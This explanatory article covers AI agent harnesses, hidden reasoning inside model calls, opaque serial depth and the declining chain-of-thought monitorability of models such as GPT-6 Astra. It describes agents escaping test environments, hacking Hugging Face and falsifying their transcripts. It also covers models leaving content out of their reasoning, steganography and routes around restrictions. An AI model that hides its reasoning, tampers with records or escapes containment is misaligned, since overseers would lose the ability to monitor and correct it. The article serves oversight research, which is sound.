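# Hidden reasoning inside AI model calls and the limits of controlling behaviour from outside

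## What is a model call, and what can the software around it see?

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task by taking actions, such as opening files, running programs or sending messages. The model itself only produces text. The software around it, which engineers call the harness, sends the model a text, reads the reply, carries out any action the reply specifies, and then sends the model the result along with everything that came before. This repeats until the task ends or something stops it.

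Guo, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *From Question Answering to Task Completion*, a survey of agent design, describe an agent as a pair, A = ⟨M, H⟩, where M is the model and H is the harness. The model interprets language, reasons, plans and proposes actions. The harness determines what information reaches the model, which actions it may take, where long-term records are kept and how the outcome is checked. They divide the harness into six parts: an observation interface, a context manager, a control loop, an action interface, a store for state and files, and a layer for verification and governance.

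"Harness" is used loosely, and in machine learning it can also mean a suite of tests that scores a model. *What makes a harness a harness* (De Macedo, 2026) proposes four conditions for the sense used here: a loop that runs during the task, tools, management of what the model reads, and at least one control that does not depend on the model following instructions. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming product, meets all four conditions, and Claude is the model inside it.

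### The agent loop

Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, set out one round of the loop as a chain:

S → Y → A → O → S′

The state S consists of the user's goal, the conversation so far, any stored memory, the available tools, and the condition of the outside world (files, databases, the clock). The harness uses S to assemble an input for the model, and the model returns a string of text, Y. The harness parses Y into an action A, such as a request to look up a customer's account. A tool or outside system executes the action and returns an observation O. The harness then combines all of this into a new state S′, where the next round starts.

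Once parsed from the model's output, A is a proposed action, meaning a tool call, command or message that the harness has not yet carried out. Nothing in the outside world has changed, and the harness can still block the action.

### Inside one call

A model call is one request to a model and everything the model computes before it returns control to the software that called it, known as the harness. The model can do a great deal of work while the harness waits.

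The model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary of K entries, typically tens or hundreds of thousands. One run of the network from input to output is a forward pass. The network converts an input of m tokens into a matrix with m rows and d columns, one row for each position in the text. To choose the next token, it multiplies the last row, h, by a learned matrix W with K rows and d columns. The product Wh contains one score for each vocabulary entry. A standard formula turns the scores into probabilities, and a decoder picks one token, often by a random draw. The model adds that token to the text and runs the network again, so a reply of a thousand tokens takes about a thousand passes.

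Current models use many of those tokens for a chain of thought, the text a model writes before its answer or action. Each token feeds into the next pass, so the model can use this text as scratch paper. According to *Thinking*, a page in Anthropic's developer documentation, Claude typically restates the problem, tries approaches, checks intermediate results and abandons paths that fail. On several current models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.2, customers cannot turn off the chain of thought.

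A model's reasoning can be much longer than its reply. According to OpenAI's developer guide *Reasoning models*, a model may write from a few hundred to tens of thousands of reasoning tokens before it responds. In the guide's sample response, 1,024 of the 1,186 output tokens are reasoning, and the customer can read only the other 162. A model can therefore make a plan, reconsider it and change it within a single call, while the harness receives only the final action.

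Some reasoning may happen only in the numbers the network passes from one layer to the next, without being written even on the scratch paper. Researchers call this latent reasoning and have begun to measure how much of it a model can do.

### Three levels of visibility

What an overseer can learn about a call depends on what material the overseer can get. *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, lists four kinds: the internal activations (the numbers inside the network), the chain of thought (the model's written reasoning), the system's external actions, and communication between agents. Messages between agents usually reach a given model as inputs and leave it as actions, so three levels are enough here: internal numbers, written reasoning, and inputs with proposed actions.

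A company that develops a model and runs it on its own machines can have all three, and OpenAI uses them. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes internal monitoring that starts with activation probes, small classifiers that check the model's internal numbers for warning signs. A model-based reviewer comes next, then an investigative agent, an automated investigation and finally people. *Best Practices for Mitigating AI Loss-of-Control Risk*, by miclchen, reports that an earlier version of the system for OpenAI's coding agents gave its reviewing model every chain of thought along with the messages, tool calls and tool outputs.

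Customers who rent a model over the internet can see much less. They have the inputs, which their own harness assembles, and the proposed actions, but not the internal numbers. No setting in Anthropic's service returns the raw text of the written reasoning. A customer can ask for a summary, which a different model writes, but the company's current models return an empty field by default. On several of them, attempts to get the reasoning included in the ordinary reply may be refused. OpenAI also withholds the raw tokens and supplies a summary only on request, though it does report how many reasoning tokens the model used. OpenAI cites safety as its reason in *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API*, and Anthropic cites preventing misuse.

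A model in the middle of a task needs its earlier reasoning to continue, so Anthropic sends the customer an encrypted copy of the full text, which the customer's harness must return unaltered with the next request. OpenAI has a similar arrangement for customers who do not let it store their conversations. The harness therefore holds the complete reasoning behind every action but cannot read it.

Models with downloadable weights are the exception. Whoever runs gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model, receives the raw chain of thought. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* advises developers not to show it to end users, but notes that it may be useful for interpretability research. Because the operator also runs the network, they can read its internal numbers too, though interpreting them takes skill.

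Outside evaluators see what the developer agrees to show them. In July 2026, agents running a cybersecurity benchmark at OpenAI escaped their test environments and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, then investigated at OpenAI for six days. According to *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026), a blog post on the published reports, they worked from about 1,300 transcripts containing the agents' written reasoning, plus a message board the agents had used. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI told them that its own researchers could not either. Henry found no mention of activations or interpretability in METR's 91 pages. These investigators therefore had the second and third levels, which is more than any customer gets, but not the first.

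Apollo Research (2026), a safety lab that tests models for deception, argues that outsiders need access to a model's internals because a model that recognises a test may behave well only until the test ends. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires less than that. According to TNW's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026), developers who sign the code must send the regulator five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation.

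### The envelope and its trace

The envelope is the part of the harness that permits, changes or blocks actions. Here, the term covers only an envelope confined to the third level, which sees only inputs and proposed actions. Many real guards see more. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that it is now common to have a language model review an agent's actions, its chain of thought, or both. But a customer's own software has only the third-level view by default, and any guard would be left with that view if a model's reasoning stopped appearing as text.

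An envelope's evidence is the trace, the time-ordered record of inputs and proposed actions. Write x for an input and a for a proposed action, and the trace after three turns is

(x₁, a₁, x₂, a₂, x₃, a₃)

where a turn is one model call and the action it proposes. The results of actions have no separate entry because they arrive as part of the next input. The record also has to sit somewhere the agent cannot reach. In the OpenAI incident the agents looked for ways to falsify their own transcripts, and Henry cites METR's finding that roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated contained some successful, small-scale tampering.

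Take an office agent with three tools. It can read a file, run a command and send a message. Lena, who works in sales, asks it to prepare the quarterly report and send it to Omar in finance. After three turns the envelope holds the following. (In practice each input repeats all the earlier material; the table lists only what is new.)

| Turn | New input to the model | Proposed action |
|---|---|---|
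| 1 | Standing instructions; descriptions of the three tools; Lena's request: "Prepare the third-quarter sales report from sales_q3.csv and send it to Omar in finance." | read_file("sales_q3.csv") |
| 2 | The contents of sales_q3.csv: 412 rows giving date, region, customer name and amount | run_command("python totals.py sales_q3.csv report.txt") |
| 3 | The command's output: "North 118,400. South 96,250. Total 214,650. Saved to report.txt." | send_message(to="Omar", text="Third-quarter sales report attached.", attachment="report.txt") |

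The envelope has allowed the first two actions and must now decide whether to allow the third, the message to Omar. Omar has received nothing yet. If the envelope approves the message, x₄ will include confirmation that it was delivered.

The trace shows that the agent opened only the file Lena named, that the recipient is the person she asked for, and that the attachment is the file the command wrote. Even the record of actions is incomplete, though. It contains the command that started totals.py and the text the program printed, but not the program's code, because the agent never opened that file.

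The larger gaps in the trace concern what happened inside the three calls. It doesn't record the alternatives the model considered. Before the third action, the model may have considered and rejected sending Omar the raw file, customer names included, or that option may never have come up. Hydari and Iqbal point out that the decoder often draws tokens at random, so the same request can lead to a different tool call on another run, and the trace records only the draw that happened.

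The table also leaves out the model's reasons. The model may have picked totals.py because the name fitted the job, because finance seemed likely to expect that format, or to bring about some other effect of running the program, and the line in the table would be the same in each case. Some Claude models write short progress notes between tool calls, which Anthropic can return as readable text. A note might offer a reason, but it would still be text written for a reader, and the considerations that produced the action could be different.

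The envelope also doesn't receive what the model has inferred about the user. The model might have inferred that the user is an employee entitled to see the figures, an outsider using Lena's account, or a tester checking how it handles customer data. An honest agent could propose the same three actions in any of these cases, and so could one that planned to behave differently once it was confident that nobody was testing it.

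A reader might find some of this in the chain of thought, but that text may now include less of the model's reasoning. TNW reported in September 2026 that, according to safety researchers, OpenAI's Astra model appears to do less of its reasoning in visible text than earlier models did. Two months later, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) concluded that models will become harder to monitor through their chains of thought as they grow more capable.

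If more of an agent's planning and judgement happens inside single model calls, how well can software that sees only the inputs and proposed actions control the agent's behaviour? Where that control is not enough, what could make up for overseers being unable to read the reasoning?

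## How much reasoning can happen inside one call without being written down?

The reason the reasoning is hidden matters a great deal to an overseer who wants to see more than is visible from the envelope. The model may never have written the reasoning down, the developer may be withholding the text from the customer, or the text may exist but mislead its readers.

OpenAI and Anthropic ordinarily withhold reasoning text from their customers, though they could release it. An issue brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, does not recommend public disclosure, because developers might feel pressure to sanitise reasoning that they expected the public to read. Researchers sometimes withhold reasoning from a monitor as an experiment. METR's *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026), for example, compares monitors that can read an agent's reasoning with monitors that cannot.

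Releasing the text would not help if it misleads. *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch* (Brodsky, 2026) reports research suggesting that monitoring can fail when the reasoning is the main clue that something has gone wrong. A model can also mislead by omission, which UK AISI tested in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). According to the Chinese news outlet 凤凰网科技, in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), the institute told models to leave certain content out of their written reasoning. Recent models did this better than older ones, though they still struggled to sustain it over tens of thousands of words. The test covered only models explicitly told to omit content, so it doesn't show how often models do so in ordinary use.

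When a model reasons without writing the reasoning down, the developer has no text of it to release, and an overseer would have to recover it from the network's internal numbers. How much of this reasoning can happen depends first on how the network is built.

### Why long reasoning has to pass through text

The standard design for language models is the transformer, a network of stacked layers. Each layer takes the numbers from the layer below, does a fixed amount of arithmetic on them and passes the result up. In a model with 60 layers, a forward pass consists of 60 of these rounds, whether the next token is "the" or the answer to a hard equation.

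Through an operation called attention, a layer can also read numbers that the network computed for earlier tokens, but only those output by the layer just beneath it. Information can therefore move up the stack or forward along the text, but never back down. Suppose a model works out at layer 58, with only two layers left, that a number is divisible by seven, and using that fact would take another forty layers. Later passes can read the fact at layer 59, but they also have only two layers left at that point. To give the fact a full stack of layers, the model has to write it down, because the written token enters the next pass at the bottom.

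*Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) calls the chain of thought a bottleneck for this reason. The bottleneck is narrow because a single token from a vocabulary of 150,000 entries carries only about 17 bits.

The limit applies only to steps that have to follow one another. A machine with enough processors can add 1,024 numbers in ten rounds by adding them in pairs, then adding the results in pairs, and so on. Extra processors would not shorten a treasure hunt in which each clue gives the location of the next. Transformers do a vast amount of parallel work in each pass but rather little serial work.

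Planning seems to need serial reasoning. Brown-Cohen and colleagues cite a 1987 result by Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis about Markov decision processes, a standard mathematical model of choosing actions under uncertainty. If some widely believed conjectures hold, circuits with few successive steps cannot solve the planning problem in general, which suggests that a network of limited depth would struggle to do much planning in one pass. But results like this describe what happens as problems grow without limit, so they don't establish how large a plan a particular model can make.

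### Counting the steps

Brown-Cohen and colleagues at Google DeepMind measure serial work in elementary operations rather than layers, because engineers have no agreed rule for what counts as one layer. They treat the network as a circuit in which each gate performs one simple operation on at most two numbers. The circuit's depth is the length of the longest path from an input to an output. Multiplying two numbers takes one step, and adding n numbers takes log₂ n steps, rounded up, because the circuit can add them in pairs.

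The paper's small example is a network with one input, two hidden layers of four units each, and one output. The first hidden layer multiplies the input by its weights and applies a simple function to each result, which takes two steps. The second multiplies (one step), adds four products (two steps) and applies the function again (one step). The output layer multiplies and adds four products, which takes three more steps. The depth is 2 + 4 + 3 = 9.

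Many different circuits can compute the same function f, so the formal definition picks the shallowest:

depth(f) = min_C max_P length(P)

Here C ranges over the circuits that compute f, and P over the paths through each circuit. The definition allows the circuit's size to grow only polynomially with the number of parameters in the network. Without that limit, any function would count as shallow, because the circuit could be an enormous lookup table of every possible answer.

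Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest run of computation between one point where a person could read what is passing through and the next. In a standard transformer, every token is such a point, so the longest run is a single forward pass. A model that writes ten thousand tokens of reasoning does far more serial work than one that answers at once, but its opaque serial depth is hardly any greater.

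Finding the shallowest circuit is usually intractable, but any circuit that computes the function gives an upper bound. Brown-Cohen and colleagues worked out bounds by hand for Gemma 3, a family of Google models with downloadable weights:

| Model | Upper bound on opaque serial depth, at maximum text length |
|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 4,490 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 6,206 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 8,754 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 11,662 |

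The largest model has about 27 times as many parameters as the smallest but only 2.6 times the depth. Text length has even less effect. For the 27B model, the bound is 11,322 + 20 log₂ T steps, where T is the number of tokens, so a full context contributes 340 of the 11,662 steps.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues also wrote a program that computes a bound on depth automatically, which comes out about 28% higher than their hand calculations. They ran it on a mixture-of-experts model, in which each layer contains many sub-networks, called experts, and only a few of them process any given token. The model had 91 billion parameters, about 11 billion of them active for each token, and the program gave a depth of 4,096. For Gemma 3 12B, which has a similar number of active parameters, it gave 11,268. They conclude that mixture-of-experts models are probably shallower than ordinary ones. They measured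 the mixture model on a text of 512 tokens and Gemma at its maximum length, but text length affects depth too weakly to account for the whole gap. The mixture model also had only 28 layers. Its parameters are spread across 64 parallel experts per layer, which add capacity but hardly any depth.

### Redwood Research's formula

All of this depends on which points one marks as readable, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave that choice to the user. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, Redwood Research, 2026) gives a rule. A point counts as readable if the model first learned from human-made material to produce ordinary text, code or images there. The developer must also not have added outputs outside what the model learned from that material, or altered the model so that it treats its tokens as some other kind of data, such as a code for its own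 internal numbers.

A company can check these conditions from the design and the training plan before training begins. But the rule ignores much of what training does to the text. If a model's chain of thought drifts into gibberish during ordinary training, its tokens still count as readable and the depth stays the same. Sheffield and colleagues accept this limitation because legibility is much harder to define and measure. A model with a low depth can therefore reason only briefly between tokens, but people may still be unable to understand those tokens.

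For a standard transformer their measure comes to roughly

depth ≈ L × (4⌈log₂ d⌉ + ⌈log₂ S⌉ + 17)

where L is the number of layers, d is the hidden size (how many numbers the network keeps for each position in the text), S is the context length in tokens, and ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. The logarithms come from the long sums inside each layer. The 17 reflects typical proportions: 7 steps for attention units of size 128, 2 because one part of each layer is usually four times as wide as the hidden size, and 8 for everything else.

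Take a model with 60 layers, a hidden size of 8,192 and a context of 131,072 tokens. Since 8,192 is 2¹³ and 131,072 is 2¹⁷,

60 × (4 × 13 + 17 + 17) = 60 × 86 = 5,160

Doubling the hidden size would add 240 steps and doubling the context would add 60. Doubling the number of layers would add 5,160.

Sheffield and colleagues say that no open-source chain-of-thought model has a depth above 17,000 by this measure, and they would be surprised if any closed model had more than twice that. The example model's depth is less than a third of the ceiling. Depth in open models has grown slowly in recent years because developers have found it easier to get more serial computation by letting models write more.

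DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, scores high on this measure because of computations that take many successive steps but involve very little arithmetic. Sheffield and colleagues attribute this to a flaw in their definition. They take the high score of another Chinese model, Kimi-K3, more seriously. Some of its layers carry a running summary of the text forward from token to token, which adds a moderate amount of depth.

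### Designs that carry numbers past the text

The growth stays slow only as long as tokens are the only way for information to get from the model's last layer back to its first, and several newer designs add another way.

In latent reasoning, the model feeds the numbers from its last layer directly into its first layer, with no token in between. COCONUT, a 2024 design from Meta, works this way. The fact stuck at layer 58 can now return to layer 1, carried in thousands of numbers instead of a 17-bit token. Each latent step adds the depth of another full pass. The example model would pass the ceiling for open models after four steps, and after 1,000 steps it would have a depth of 5,160,000, about 300 times that ceiling.

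Some variants look more like text. One trains the model to use invented tokens that have no meaning in any human language. Another feeds the model a blend of several possible next words. Sheffield and colleagues multiply the depth by the number of steps in both cases, because the model did not learn a meaning for invented tokens or blends from human material.

A full-bandwidth transformer, which Wang and colleagues proposed in 2026, may be more misleading to an overseer. It writes ordinary tokens but also passes a set of internal numbers from each forward pass to the next. An overseer could read a normal chain of thought while these numbers carried unwritten reasoning. This can continue through the whole context, so the depth of the example model could reach 5,160 × 131,072, or about 676 million.

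Looped transformers are a milder case. They run some or all of their layers several times before emitting a token. Running all 60 layers of the example model twice gives a depth of 10,320, the same as an ordinary model with 120 layers, so the word "looped" is not very informative without the number of loops. In a more drastic variant, the loops share their stored attention numbers and depth grows with every token.

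| Design, using the 60-layer example | What goes back to the bottom of the stack | Approximate depth |
|---|---|---|
| Standard transformer | One readable token per pass | 5,160 |
| Looped, all layers run twice | Internal numbers, once per token | 10,320 |
| Latent reasoning, 1,000 steps | Internal numbers at every step | 5,160,000 |
| Full-bandwidth, full context | A readable token and internal numbers at every step | 676 million |

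Brown-Cohen and colleagues mention that researchers might be able to translate latent steps into words. The steps would then count as readable, and the depth would fall again. The model DiffusionGemma drafts text by repeatedly revising it and keeps internal numbers between revisions. Another Google DeepMind team has argued that it can often tell what those numbers encode. Sheffield and colleagues welcome this work but doubt that it can fully replace a readable chain of thought, and they expect it to become less effective as models grow.

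### What models solve without writing

A model's depth limits how many unwritten steps it can take. Researchers have to find out by experiment how much it accomplishes in those steps, usually by giving it a problem and making it answer immediately.

UK AISI tested this with mathematics. 凤凰网科技 reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, with no written working, solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The best model the institute had tested before solved problems that would take the student about 6 minutes. These times measure how hard the problems are for people, not how long the models compute.

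*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, a post by researchers who worked on the earlier paper *Think Fast*, covers a wider range of tasks. They set out to estimate Astra's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, at which the model succeeds half the time. They ran Astra on 37 sets of problems and instructed it to give its final answer as the first token of its reply, without planning or checking. Astra produced no reasoning tokens.

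Astra did too well for the method to work properly. It scored 98% or more on ten of the sets, and the fitted curve put its horizon at 150 minutes, a figure the researchers did not trust. They then added ten imaginary sets of problems lasting 2 to 96 hours, assumed Astra would fail all of them, and got a horizon of about 19 minutes. Their overall guess is 15 to 40 minutes, with a plausible range from 8 minutes to an hour. A reader objected that nothing in the data justified the imaginary failures. The researchers replied that a curve fitted to solved tasks isn't informative either, and that Astra already fails many shorter puzzles. The estimate does depend on the imaginary sets, since changing their number and length moves its central value between 13 minutes and 1.6 hours.

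GPT-5.5, an earlier OpenAI model, had a horizon of 3 minutes on the same suite. *Think Fast* had forecast, from data up to April 2026, that horizons could pass 7 minutes by 2028 and would reach about 30 minutes by the end of the decade.

The raw scores need no imaginary problems, and they show a clear jump. These are the percentages each model got right without written reasoning:

| Task | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
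|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | 39 | 77 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract visual patterns) | 1 | 55 |
| Following a chain of lookups | 63 | 100 |
| Chess puzzles | 34 | 78 |
| Sudoku | 25 | 31 |
| KenKen (arithmetic grid puzzles) | 3 | 15 |

The two models received different prompts, and the researchers took one answer per question from Astra and eight from GPT-5.5. They don't think these differences meaningfully affected the results.

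The gains are very uneven. Astra's estimated horizon is about 24 minutes on competition mathematics alone, but only 17 seconds on the Tower of London, a puzzle that psychologists use to test planning, and 15 seconds on KenKen. Such puzzles usually require trying something, seeing that it fails and going back, which is hard to do in a fixed number of steps. One commenter on the post argued that even four minutes of hidden planning would be enough for a person to think about how to escape and which harmless-looking actions to start with. Another thought that 15 minutes to an hour was too little for serious long-term planning against competent monitors. The puzzle results somewhat support the second commenter, since Astra's unwritten planning appears to be much weaker than its unwritten mathematics. Still, designing a monitor around the mathematics score would be the more cautious choice.

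Both depth and the number of positions where the network can compute in parallel limit unwritten reasoning. The researchers also appended strings of counting numbers (1, 2, 3 and so on) to some of the questions, and adding 500 numbers raised Astra's score on competition mathematics by about 12 percentage points. The numbers carry no information about the problem and add almost nothing to the depth, but they give the network more positions for parallel computation. Some of the tokens in an ordinary chain of thought may help the model in the same way, whatever the words are.

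### Why is Astra's reasoning harder to monitor?

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a "substantial decrease" in chain-of-thought monitorability compared with earlier models, as quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. OpenAI measured the extent to which the chain of thought contains incriminating information when the model misbehaves, according to a passage reproduced in *Astra is hard to monitor*, a post on the forum LessWrong.

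The cause is much less certain. Some reports suggested that Astra is a looped transformer. Others suggested that OpenAI had deliberately limited visibility into the model to make it more capable, though TNW noted that the company has not confirmed this. Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher and co-author of the Redwood paper, wrote that Astra seemed to solve hard competition problems "entirely in its head". OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, complained of "confused reporting". He also said that the depth of Astra's computation graph is within a factor of two of GPT-4's, which is the only firm architectural fact in the dispute.

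If Pachocki was counting depth roughly as Redwood does, that statement rules out long chains of latent reasoning or a full-bandwidth design in Astra, because three latent steps through a stack as deep as GPT-4's would already break the limit. Astra could still be looping its layers a little. Sheffield and colleagues think it plausible that OpenAI's best models before Astra were about as deep as GPT-4 or somewhat shallower, which would allow Astra to be two or three times as deep as those models. They equate even a doubling of depth with years of growth in ordinary models. They conclude that the public evidence is consistent with greater depth being a significant part of the explanation, but that the cause remains unclear.

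Training could have produced some of the same effect with no change in depth. In 2024, Deng and colleagues described a way to teach a model to do several reasoning steps within a single pass, using the same layers, instead of writing them out. A more capable model may also recognise a solution that a weaker one would have to work out in writing. Astra is not the only model affected. 凤凰网科技 reports that Google DeepMind found its Gemini 4 Argon less monitorable than earlier versions, which a design specific to OpenAI would not explain.

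Alternatively, Astra may write its reasoning down but leave out or disguise the incriminating parts. OpenAI's measure would fall in that case too, because it tracks only whether the evidence appears in the text. The *Think Fast* suite includes four tests of steganography, the hiding of messages inside innocent-looking text, and Astra scored at most 5 points above or below GPT-5.5 on each. This is weak evidence that Astra has not become much better at hiding messages in its writing, but it tells us nothing about plain omission, which doesn't require steganography.

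The no-writing tests also measure what Astra can do when told to answer at once. In ordinary use it gets no such instruction and has room for thousands of tokens, and these scores can't show how much reasoning it leaves unwritten then. Depth figures for Astra and its predecessor, calculated in the same way, would at least show how much of the change could come from the architecture. In *Proposal for tracking architecture on monitorability* (2026), Redwood Research asks AI companies to regularly report externally verified information of this kind.

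## Why would control shift to the harness as reasoning moves inside the model?

Some engineers think that better models make the software around them more important. Shaket (2026), in *Agent harness engineering*, written for Red Hat's developer site, describes a division of labour. Capabilities move into the model, while engineers enforce permissions, policy and sandboxing (keeping the agent in an isolated environment) as infrastructure. The argument behind this view has three premises and a conclusion:

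1. An overseer can check behaviour only where something is visible.
2. Earlier agents split planning, criticism and choice across many model calls, and the harness could see what passed between them.
3. Newer models do all of this inside one call.
4. So the harness has fewer places to check, and the checks at the boundary, where the model proposes an action, matter more.

### From scripted steps to one call

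The second premise describes a design that was common in 2023 and 2024. Liu calls it the agentic workflow in *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness*, a report for the United Nations University. A developer wrote out the steps, called the model at fixed points with scripted inputs, and used ordinary code to handle its output. Developers did this mainly to get better answers. In one well-known demonstration, an iterative loop around GPT-3.5 raised its score on a coding test from 48.1% to 95.1%, higher than GPT-4's score in a single attempt.

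Models of that period made too many mistakes to run a long task alone. *The Evolution of the Agent Harness* (McAteer, 2026) points out that an agent that gets each step right 95% of the time will finish a 20-step task only about 36% of the time. Reasoning models arrived in late 2024. In February 2025, Claude Code gave the model a command line and access to files, and replaced human approval of every change with permission rules. According to McAteer, models have since kept taking over the harness's functions, and engineers have kept deleting the parts the model no longer needs.

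*Qwen-Planner-Agent* (2026), a framework for agents that operate mobile phones, is a recent example. Its harness supplies the constraints and keeps the trace, and the model does all the planning and replanning.

### Counting the checks

Suppose an older-style pipeline uses 12 model calls to choose one action, such as the office agent's message to Omar. Three calls each draft a plan, three more criticise the drafts, and three revise them. One call picks the best plan, one turns it into a tool call, and the last reviews the tool call and releases it. The harness carries the text from each model call to the next, so it can read the work and stop the process after any call.

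A reasoning model can draft, criticise, revise and choose in its chain of thought, and return only the tool call.

| | 12-call pipeline | Single call |
|---|---|---|
| Intermediate outputs the harness can read | 11 | 0 |
| Proposed actions | 1 | 1 |
| Points where the harness could intervene | 12 | 1 |
| Share of those points at the boundary | 8% | 100% |

Both designs have one check at the boundary. When reasoning moves inside the model, the other checks disappear, so the boundary check makes up a larger share of the total without becoming any better. Control shifts to the boundary in a useful sense only if someone strengthens that check.

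How much developers would have to strengthen the remaining check depends on how effective the lost checks were. If each of the 12 had an independent 20% chance of catching a harmful plan, the chance that at least one caught it would be 1 − 0.8¹², or about 93%. A single check would need a 93% chance of catching the plan to match them. Assuming independence overstates the loss, because a reviewer that misses a problem in the first draft is likely to miss it again in the revision. Even with independent checks, the chance would be 36% if the harmful idea appeared in only two of the 12 outputs. The 12 are also only opportunities to check for harm, since developers built these pipelines for accuracy, and a script that just passes text along doesn't check it.

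The harness loses some power to intervene as well. Each call in the pipeline works from what the harness gives it. If one draft proposes sending Omar the raw customer file, the harness can delete that draft, and the call that picks a plan will have to choose from the others. When a single call both drafts the plans and picks one, the harness can't remove an option because the drafts never pass through it.

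Even the number of proposed actions can fall. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* advises developers to let Claude orchestrate its own actions, so that tool results don't all have to pass through the text the model reads. If the office agent wrote one program that read the sales file, computed the totals and sent the message, the envelope might receive one proposed action instead of three. The harness could still check each tool call as the program made it, if its designers had put a check there.

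### Queries that never cross the interface

*Computing with Agentic Oracles* (Wang, 2026) gives a formal account of the same change. It uses a setup from the theory of computation in which a program does its own work but can also query an oracle, a black box that returns answers. The program represents the harness, and the oracle represents the model.

The simpler kind of oracle is stationary. Whenever the program sends it a query q, it draws its answer from the same probability distribution. An agentic oracle also has a hidden state, h, and may have access to an environment in some state e, such as a set of files. One call then works like this:

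(q, h, e) → Γ → (r, h′)

Γ is an internal transcript that can contain further queries from the oracle to itself, tool calls, intermediate results, evaluations and revisions. The oracle determines where the transcript ends. The transcript determines a new hidden state h′ and a response r, and the program receives only r.

Wang then defines an "internalized-query" oracle. It has the same ability to generate responses as some stationary oracle, but it internally handles queries that a program would have sent to the stationary oracle one by one. The 12-call pipeline is a program that queries a stationary oracle 12 times. If an internalized-query oracle with the same ability handles those steps, the program sends one query and receives one response. The intermediate steps are then hidden from the program, even though the model is no more capable.

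Wang focuses mainly on cost, which is the sum of an orchestration cost for the tokens the program can see and an agentic cost for the hidden ones. An oracle that keeps intermediate results internal can be cheaper because the same material doesn't have to cross the interface repeatedly. Developers therefore have a financial reason to move work inside the call, regardless of the effect on oversight.

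The encrypted reasoning that Anthropic's customers return with each request closely resembles the hidden state. Wang notes that when hidden state persists, the same query can get different responses at different times. A developer who has tested an agent's response to a visible input therefore can't assume that the agent will respond the same way later in a task.

Wang's oracle may also change its environment in the middle of a call. Cao, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *The Auton Agentic AI Framework*, exclude this by definition. Their model of an agent has a set of external actions and a separate "latent reasoning space", Z, which covers all internal deliberation, whether or not the model writes it down. For any reasoning step z in Z,

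T(s′ | s, z) = δ(s′ − s)

which means that the outside world is in the same state after the step as before it. Safety constraints apply only to the external actions.

The argument for boundary checks depends on every action that can affect the world reaching the envelope first, even though the reasoning behind it does not. But if the company running the model lets it search the web or run code before replying, those actions, like the reasoning, may not reach the customer's envelope.

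### The two jobs of a harness

A harness helps the model think, for example by splitting a task into steps, prompting the model to criticise its own work, and reminding it of the plan. It also limits what the model may do, through measures such as permissions, sandboxes and control over credentials. Better models make much of the help unnecessary, but they don't remove the need for limits.

Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes harnesses as sets of assumptions about what the model can't do alone, which become outdated as models improve. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to end its work too early as it approached the limit on how much text it could handle, so engineers added a step that cleared the context and started afresh. timetobuildbob's *Harness Design Moves, Not Shrinks* reports that Anthropic dropped another step, which divided coding work into short sprints, once Claude Opus 4.6 could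 stay coherent without it.

Limited evidence suggests that stronger models depend less on the choice of harness. *Beyond the Model* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares OpenHands, an elaborate harness, with a minimal one on a public leaderboard for repairing software bugs. OpenHands added 13.6 percentage points to Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score but only 5.5 points to a stronger model's. *Smart models probably don't need their own harness* (micjm, 2026) analyses results for 13 models that the finance company Ramp ran both in their own harnesses and in a generic one. GPT-6 Luna lost 9.8 points in the generic harness, while Claude Opus 5.5 gained 3.4. Across all 13, stronger models tended to lose less, but the result just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.051), and model intelligence accounted for only about 30% of the variation.

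An elaborate harness still seems able to help stronger models with hard, open-ended work. When Hu and colleagues ran ten open-weight models themselves, the elaborate harness helped less with bug repair as models improved, but it could benefit the stronger models on tasks such as writing a whole software project. They ran every model with its thinking mode off, so their experiments provide little evidence about models that plan at length inside a call. McAteer cites Harness-Bench, in which one model's score on the same 106 tasks ranged from 52.4 to 76.2 depending on its harness.

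Miessler's *The Answer to the Harness Question* suggests why the evidence is mixed. As models improve, instructions about how to do a task lose value, while information about what the user wants gains value because a smarter model can do more with it. The instructions that shrink are the step-by-step guidance, which used to produce intermediate outputs that a harness could read.

None of these measurements covers the second job. Hu and colleagues set permissions aside as an external constraint, and task scores don't reward a harness for blocking something harmful. In *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, Zhu and Cai (2026) point out that better reasoning does not determine the permissions of the tools a model uses. A mediocre model with an administrator's password can delete a database record that a brilliant model with read-only access can't. Zhu and Cai also separate three kinds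 of improvement that people tend to lump together as autonomy: choosing better actions, having more actions available, and having better means of authorising, verifying and undoing them. In the research they reviewed, evidence for the first two was often more direct than for the third.

The second job grows because companies give capable agents more access. According to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, the company now routinely gives Claude enough access to take down an internal service, which it would have rejected outright a year earlier. Capable models are also better at finding unexpected routes to a goal, including routes around restrictions that nobody thought to write down. Limits that held a weak model may therefore have gaps that only a stronger one finds.

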